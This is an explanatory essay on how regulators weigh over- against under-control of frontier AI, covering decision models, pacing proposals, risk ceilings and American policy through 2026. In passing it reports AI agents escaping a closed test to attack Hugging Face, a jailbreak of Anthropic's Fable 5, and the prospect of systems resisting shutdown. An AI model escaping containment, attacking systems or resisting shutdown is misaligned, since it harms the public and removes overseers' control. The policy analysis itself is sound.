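The ratio depends heavily on moral disagreements about delay. Suppose a miss kills all 8 billion people alive, while a false alarm delays superintelligence by ten years. If superintelligence would have prevented all of the 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom counts, the delay results in 620 million deaths, and a miss is about 13 times as bad. Fairly small disagreements about the probability of harm can then reverse the decision. When the evidence is neutral (a likelihood ratio of 1), a regulator who puts that probability at 10% should restrict, and one who puts it at 5% should allow.

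Someone who counts all future generations would consider extinction vastly worse than a ten-year delay, so even faint evidence of danger could justify restriction. This argument is limited by the chance that a ban becomes permanent. If that chance is 2%, and a permanent ban would lose nearly everything that extinction would, then failing to restrict dangerous AI can be at most about 50 times as bad as restricting safe AI, however valuable the future is.

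Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups will dispute every number in the formula. They may also distrust the tests. For people who completely distrust the science, discriminability is zero, so they rely only on their own view of the probabilities and costs. One group wants to remove all restrictions on AI, another wants to shut it down, and neither will change its position because of a test result. This is a reason to have the tests run by people both sides trust.

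### Waiting, monitoring and sandboxes

A regulator can also put off the final decision. Kaivanto recommends restricting a technology immediately only if wrongly approving it would be so much worse than wrongly restricting it that almost no test result would change the decision, and approving it immediately in the opposite case. In between, he recommends waiting and monitoring.

This middle zone can be very wide. With the poor test and the margin in Kaivanto's illustrations, immediate restriction makes sense only if a miss is at least 210 times as bad as a false alarm. Immediate approval makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 2.6 times as bad as a miss. Even the example in which the regulator restricts 96% of harmless technologies falls between these limits.

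A technology is either in use or not while a regulator monitors it, so waiting can itself be a mistake. One compromise is a sandbox, a limited trial in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 open sandboxes around the world. That year, Britain's medicines regulator opened one for medical devices that use AI. The limits on time and scale keep the harm from a mistake small while the regulator and the company learn about the product.

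Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of AI but not the general-purpose models behind them, because those models' uses are too open-ended for a regulator to estimate the consequences of an error. A sandbox also limits the damage only if the system stays inside it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in a closed test.

Waiting is most valuable before an irreversible decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a government should build on a wilderness when its value might become clearer later. The government can still build if it waits, but it can't restore the wilderness once it has built. Kaivanto counts the lost chance to learn among the losses from a miss. By the same reasoning, a ban would destroy the chance to learn from using AI only if nobody could lift it.

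Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* proposes keeping options open in this way. Governments would build up their capacity now but avoid overregulating in the meantime. This strategy appeals to people who are unsure which error is worse, but it protects against a catastrophe only if governments recognise the danger in time and then use the capacity they have built.

### How people learn about the danger

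Whether a government should wait also depends on how it would learn about the dangers. Some become clearer over time, because researchers study them or slow effects appear. Others show up only when many people use the technology.

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt new technology because they make different assumptions about how people learn its risks. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model (2024), people learn about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not they use the technology, so they have a reason to delay. In Joshua Gans's model, people learn about AI's harms by adopting it, which can justify faster adoption as long as they can reverse it.

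Each model fits part of the problem. Nobody could have learned how chatbots affect schoolwork without releasing them, and a school can stop using them. But if the danger is a system that resists being switched off, widespread use could reveal it too late to stop it. Gans's argument doesn't apply in that case, because it requires reversibility.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, combine testing with a later decision. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or first try it on a limited group. The probability of learning how harmful it is rises with the size of the group:

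probability of learning = (number of testers / κ)^α

Here κ is the number of testers needed to make learning certain, and α, which is below 1, describes how quickly information accumulates. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a test on 10,000 people has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, and a test on 250,000 has a 50% chance. If α is 0.1, the smaller test has a 63% chance.

The developer in this model is more optimistic than the rest of society and doesn't bear the harm to outsiders. Economists would usually recommend a tax equal to that harm. But a developer who expects little harm expects a low tax, so it releases the system too early. The regulator could raise the tax to compensate, but it would need to know how optimistic the developer is, and developers can withhold that information.

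Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule solves this problem. The regulator first either permits the release or requires a limited test. After the test, it decides whether to allow a wider release or order the company to withdraw the system. The regulator bases these decisions on its own assessment of the risk, so it never needs to know what the developer believes. Companies sometimes run such tests voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

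The model allows for catastrophic harm, but it assumes that harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for misinformation but poor for a system that could help a single user make a virus, or one that escapes before it has any users. For those dangers, a small test might be almost as dangerous as a full release.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a setting where people learn both by waiting and by using the technology. They assume that a company can never scale a technology back down, and that it cares less than society does about the dangers or more about the gains. They find that a regulator should impose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator tightens or loosens the cap as it learns more.

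The regulator sets the cap at the point to which it would advance the technology if it were in charge, and the company may go no further. If the company chooses to go more slowly, it probably has bad news that the regulator lacks, since it is otherwise the more eager of the two. Its caution then benefits society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, society does at least as well on average under this cap as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly. This holds whatever extra information the company has and however eager it is, and no other rule offers a better guarantee.

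This worst-case guarantee avoids the tie that defeats maximin because it considers the worst case for what the company knows and wants, while the regulator still uses ordinary probabilities for whether the technology is dangerous. If those probabilities are badly wrong, the cap will be wrong too, and the company's caution will help only if its own estimate is better. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company and the regulator start with the same beliefs about the danger, whereas disagreement is the main difficulty for Guerreiro and colleagues.

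A speed limit also has the practical advantage that the regulator has no reason to abandon it halfway. If it did, a company might press ahead in the hope that the government would relax the rule once the technology was in place. But the model doesn't show how fast AI should advance in practice. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause seems premature in hindsight, because continued progress has since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. Someone who thinks the world avoided harm by luck could draw a different conclusion.

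### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Pacing means controlling when AI reaches a given level of capability, usually by slowing progress without stopping it for long.

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out four ways to limit the pace of AI development. The simplest, which the group sees as a stopgap, is a temporary pause during which companies could use all their computing power to serve customers but none to improve their models. A milder rule would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable.

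Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish what they did with the 25%. A company that used it to improve its products would then reveal the results to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to keep them secret.

Instead of setting these minimum shares, the government could let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest. It would hardly slow progress at all if AI didn't speed up research much, so people who doubt that AI will do so might accept the rule.

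The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government might require it to stay below, say, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. The group acknowledges that this is enormously high. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour. But the group doubts that companies could easily achieve even 1% while AI was improving so quickly.

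A limit on risk would reward a company for making its systems safer, whereas a limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike. But a limit on risk would be easier to abuse, because it would depend much more on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September because he thinks work on preventing AI's risks needs time to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He proposes that companies give independent evaluators permanent access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress,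 and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He also wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China to keep it from overtaking the United States during the slowdown.

In November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness can make the risks much worse, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is itself racing to superintelligence. If he is right, a slowdown in which companies only carried out today's safety practices more carefully would achieve little.

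OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* holds that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should set the pace of AI. Setting the pace requires some way to measure progress. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

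On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This training can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

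The AI Futures Project would combine many tests into one index and keep some of them secret, which would make cheating harder. Even a perfect measure of capability would not fully measure danger, because two equally capable models can differ in how reliably they do what people intend.

### Testing a risk ceiling against a deadline

A government that slows AI down might want to promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the delay won't be long enough for a rival country to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether it could keep both promises.

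In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and the monthly hazard is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The danger of running the current model is h, the danger of each further step in capability is k, and the stock of safety knowledge is S. The hazard halves each time S rises by about 0.69. Slowing down means spending more months with dangerous models without avoiding any of the steps, so it reduces the total risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time.

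Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task, and the chance of catastrophe in that time is 75%. The government allows a year of delay, so the company has 30 months. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

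Running the final model without safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months of safety work, however it arranges the schedule. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the work takes more than 30 months and no policy can keep both promises.

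He then describes a policy that can keep both promises. For the first year, the company devotes all its computing power to safety research. It then follows its original development plan a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the work that would have taken half of it now takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. A cheaper version leaves some computing power for customers, but works only if safety research is more productive.

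| Productivity of safety research (1 = assumed value) | Can the government keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe | Value of AI services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | | |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 8% | 13% |
| 1, same policy | Yes | 2% | 13% |
| 1, cheapest version | Yes | 8% | 4.1% |

Cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would leave customers with no AI services for 30 months. The loss over five years is only 13% of the value of services because, in the model, AI services are worth far more afterwards. Few governments would survive long enough to see that benefit. The version with the smallest loss is easier to imagine, but it still removes about half the value of services over the first two years.

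The inputs are judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project offered its figures only as examples, including a guess that a good system of risk limits would reduce that chance from 75% to 40%. Gan assumes such a system would work like a one-year pause at the start, and calculates from this that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. The true figure could be much higher or close to zero.

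If it is zero, slowing down can make matters worse. In the model, the rule that sets minimum shares for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule restricting AI research to older models raises it by 16.8 points. A one-year pause at the start would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because the company would have more computing power afterwards and would pass through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that a rapid jump in capability is no more dangerous than a gradual one, which people who worry about an overhang reject.

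A government also has to decide whether to accept more delay or more danger if safety research is less productive than assumed. Under a ceiling, the danger stays limited but the delay grows. Gan's version of the ceiling delays AI by 25 months if the research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If the government instead fixes how companies divide their computing power, AI arrives on schedule but the danger grows. Someone should therefore prefer a ceiling if they mainly fear too little control, and fixed shares if they mainly fear delay.

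A monthly ceiling also protects less than it seems to. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policies in the table do much better because they keep the danger far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on risk over the whole period would make the promised level of safety clearer.

The best time to slow down is uncertain too. Bostrom's timing formula led him to favour a short pause once the advanced system exists. In Gan's basic scenario, a one-year pause works best at the beginning, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. Starting after about nine months is better if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. Even then, the later pause reduces the risk only slightly more than the early one, to 27%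 instead of 30%.

People who find 75% absurdly high can scale the model down. If the risk at full speed were 5%, the policy that leaves 8% in the table would leave roughly 0.3%, and customers would lose the same amount of services. Removing almost 5 percentage points of risk still matters a great deal if the catastrophe is extinction, but it is much less than 67 points. Gan doesn't measure services and risk on a common scale, so his model can't show whether the reduction in risk is worth the lost services.

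A government may be able to reduce the danger without delaying AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a company that takes extra computing power for safety from its customers and leaves its other research alone. Giving up 11.5% of the services from an 18-month period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, if the company does most of the extra safety work early. Customers would get less service, but every advance in AI would still arrive on time, so someone who fears delay above all has little reason to object.

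One company can't do nearly as much alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. If one slows down, its rivals only partly match it. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint interests would extend the 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. But that would add more than four years, and the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

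## How policymakers in the United States have weighed the two errors

American officials have made decisions about frontier AI without figures like Gan's, sometimes within hours. But they have usually said which error they feared, and both California and the federal government have changed their approach since 2023.

### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models harmed or imminently threatened the public. Developers would also have needed a way to switch off any model they controlled.

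Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, fearing both misdirected control and over-control. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill could hold back useful innovation. It would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the use was risky.

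He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but he wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

Newsom's complaint that small models can be as dangerous as large ones would mean the bill was too narrow, which legislators could have fixed by extending it, while his complaint that it burdened harmless uses would mean it was too broad. He gave no evidence that the public would relax once the bill passed. His point about risky settings makes sense for software that screens job applicants, but less so for a general-purpose model, which can summarise emails for one customer and look for flaws in a power company's software for another.

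Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" in a press release from the California State Senate. He argued that catastrophic threats might appear quickly. None appeared in the year before California passed another law, but that is weak evidence against a risk that might be 1% a year.

### A narrower law

Newsom asked a group of experts to help him write better rules. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, led the group. In its draft of March 2025, the group wrote that it was unsure whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but that if they are, the consequences of doing nothing are extremely serious. The final version, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, followed in June. It found that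 evidence of some dangers had grown since the draft, including evidence that models could help novices with biological weapons.

The group recommended that companies publish their safety practices, report harmful incidents and let outsiders assess their models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. These measures produce information, so they limit the harm from a wrong guess in either direction. The group also advised against using computing power alone to decide which models a law should cover, which was similar to Newsom's complaint.

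In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which follows much of this advice. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Risks from information that is easy to find elsewhere don't count. The threshold of 50 people is far lower than the million deaths in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, so the law can apply to disasters that most people would call large accidents.

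SB 53 requires the biggest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. The law has no equivalent of the shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

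From the start of 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. This review is weaker than the sunset clause Broughel proposed for licensing laws, because SB 53 stays in force if legislators ignore the recommendations. That weakness matters less for SB 53, which requires developers to publish and report information, than it would for a ban.

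### Federal policy before 2026

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described AI as a source of both promise and peril. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and it directed the Commerce Department to keep updating the definition of those models.

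Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), the stated objection was that the requirement threatened to slow innovation and cede America's lead in AI to China. Congress had no part in either decision. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, whether the order was mistaken or sound.

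Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy so early. It also told federal agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, called for research into how to understand and control AI systems, and proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The administration therefore accepted that AI could be dangerous, but saw the danger as coming mainly from foreign rivals, cyberattacks and weapons.

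### Attempts to block state laws

The administration and much of the industry also want to stop states from writing their own AI laws. Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. The table shows the main attempts and their status at the start of December 2026.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
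| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws | In force, but no court has ruled on the theory behind it |
| March 2026 | A White House request that Congress pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | The commission has asked for comments |
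| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would bar new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for AI developers | A sponsor is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

The White House's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, begins by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". The worry is that 50 state legislatures will over-control AI at once.

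The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the association expects because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster. Without that assumption, the estimated savings fall to around $40 billion.

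A panel in Washington on 1 December covered both sides. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, complained of state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He said inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses and might lead some services to leave a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wants Congress to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a broad ban on state laws. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" and objected to a proposal to block some of their laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

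Schruers's example shows a real problem, and a national rule would fix it. But people could then no longer discover a mistake by comparing states with different rules, for example if Utah required incident reports and Texas didn't. If Congress blocked state laws without passing a strong law of its own, the whole country would have too little control over AI, and no state could correct the mistake.

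Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a less strict law this spring, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the new law as based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. It is hard to know whether Colorado corrected an over-strict law or weakened a good one, because the original never had time to show its effects.

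### The voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Administration officials then disagreed about which error to fear. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model testing to give more weight to security. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

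Trump at first refused to sign an executive order on AI testing because he didn't want to slow innovation. According to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, the version he signed on 2 June was almost the same but cut the government's time to review a model from 90 days to 30.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with a concern about over-control, saying that America leads partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

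Officials tried to limit both errors by making the review short and voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out gaps in this approach. A developer can decline to take part, the tests may cover too few models, and 30 days may not be long enough to find the danger. Government systems that hold sensitive details about models also become a new target for spies and hackers. And a review before release comes too late to prevent an attack during internal testing, such as the one on Hugging Face in July.

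The order added that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. This clause limits only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore does not promise that there would be no compulsory licensing, although people often read it that way.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and the White House learned of it.

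Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat it did not describe. A letter arrived in the early evening, and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

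In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use the models and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws on exports that a foreign military could use for intelligence but didn't explain why these models needed controls, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, and some of its own staff were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

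Two weeks of negotiation followed. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that the government let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards. Fable returned the next day.

The case for the controls is that the danger was serious and the company wouldn't act. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted reluctantly (quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A senior White House official told Politico, "Our hands were tied" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Officials may also have acted because they feared that China had obtained access to Mythos, which it could use or try to copy (Semafor's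 *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

Anthropic considered the order a clear case of over-control. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and wrote that recalling every model with such a weakness would essentially stop releases of new frontier models. The consultancy Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

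If other models could do the same damage, withdrawing Fable prevented very little, however alarming the jailbreak looked. In Kaivanto's formula, the harm from a miss would be small. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. But a method that finds minor flaws in one demonstration might find serious ones with more effort. The argument also doesn't apply to the worry about China, which concerned Mythos itself, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its abilities.

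The reversal also doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake. The government may have made Anthropic fix a real problem, or it may have needed a face-saving way to undo a mistake. In both cases, the harm from the shutdown was ordinary. Hundreds of millions of people lost a product for less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Control without clear rules

Many critics objected to how officials decided, without addressing how dangerous Fable was. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting an AI model, so companies can lose their main product under undisclosed criteria. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law makes the process transparent and fair.

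Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had evaluated the risk itself, but confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said they did not need to. He said such evaluations happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Officials had told that unit in June to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders could not check the one behind this decision.

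The legal basis was also shaky. Export law mainly concerns goods and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the law "a strained fit" for a model that runs on its developer's own servers. The Biden administration had planned a formal export category for model weights, but in May 2025 Trump's officials cancelled the whole rule that contained it because they considered the rule too burdensome. The government therefore had to improvise when it wanted to act quickly.

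The public evidence best supports the last of these three readings. Nobody without access to the government's evidence can tell whether the shutdown prevented serious harm, but its procedural faults are on record. Those faults matter for future errors in both directions, because when officials publish neither their standard nor their findings, they and everyone else will have trouble learning from a mistake.

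The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require a written finding before any emergency order, notice to congressional committees within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless officials present new evidence. The 30-day limit would have made no difference to Fable, which returned after 19 days, but the written finding might have. But the proposal would also require proof of "broad, ongoing harm", so the government couldn't stop a model that could help someone make a virus until harm had already occurred.

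### Licensing in all but name

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary. Kessler more or less confirmed this when he told the House committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June order.

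The complaint also comes from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

The administration finished the framework by early August but has kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. After a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, officials agreed in September to produce records about the framework, then refused in November to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

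In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has been able to see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question directly affects safety, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and a rule that excluded foreign testers would leave fewer people to find a dangerous flaw.

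Conner warns that secret approval could also let a president give one political party early access to the best models, or delay a company he dislikes while approving a competitor in which his family has invested. This is a small version of the fear that institutions built to control AI could help someone hold on to power. Conner thinks it is reasonable to suspect such motives because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls. Conner also allows that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

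Some secrecy is easy to justify, since a published hacking test would help people train models to pass it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and suggests a compromise based on older export rules. For decades, officials published how strong encryption had to be to require a licence but kept classified how they assessed it. They could likewise publish which abilities trigger a review of an AI model but keep the tests secret.

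### California's suit against OpenAI

While federal officials restricted a model before it had done any known damage, California acted after an attack, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

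Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim rests on a rule written for AI, so if he wins, part of the problem was that nobody had enforced existing California law. He also dismissed talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. That makes the attack sound like ordinary negligence, which courts know how to handle. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If so, a verdict against OpenAI would change less than a rule for all developers.

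The suit also carries a cost for the state. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Newsom had worried in 2024 about harming this industry, but by November 2026 California's attorney general was willing to sue one of the state's biggest companies.

A lawsuit can punish a developer and persuade others to be more careful, but Bonta took four months to file this one, and a verdict may take years. SB 1047 would have let his office act over an imminent threat as well as harm. But the bill's shutdown requirement would probably not have prevented the attack, because someone has to notice that agents have escaped before switching them off. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs.

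### Which error American officials call catastrophic

Congress may soon replace some of these improvised decisions with laws. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Trump remains president, so a bill will probably need support from both parties.

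Several of the proposals treat too little control as potentially catastrophic. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a clause in the FRONTIER Act that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the Atlantic Council's test, this clause would allow action before any harm, and it could apply to a company's internal test, like the one at OpenAI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

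The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. If the government never set up the agency, the pause could continue indefinitely, as Ord's moratorium could, but it would apply only in the United States.

These American documents treat over-control as a much smaller kind of loss. Trump's orders present it as a threat to innovation, security and American dominance, and Newsom presented it as a threat to innovation and the public good. None of the documents estimates how many people would die because regulation delayed AI that could have cured them, which is the centre of Bostrom's argument, and none warns that a ban could become permanent. Trump's orders argue from the national interest, though losing the AI race to China might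 be a disaster for the world as well as for the United States.

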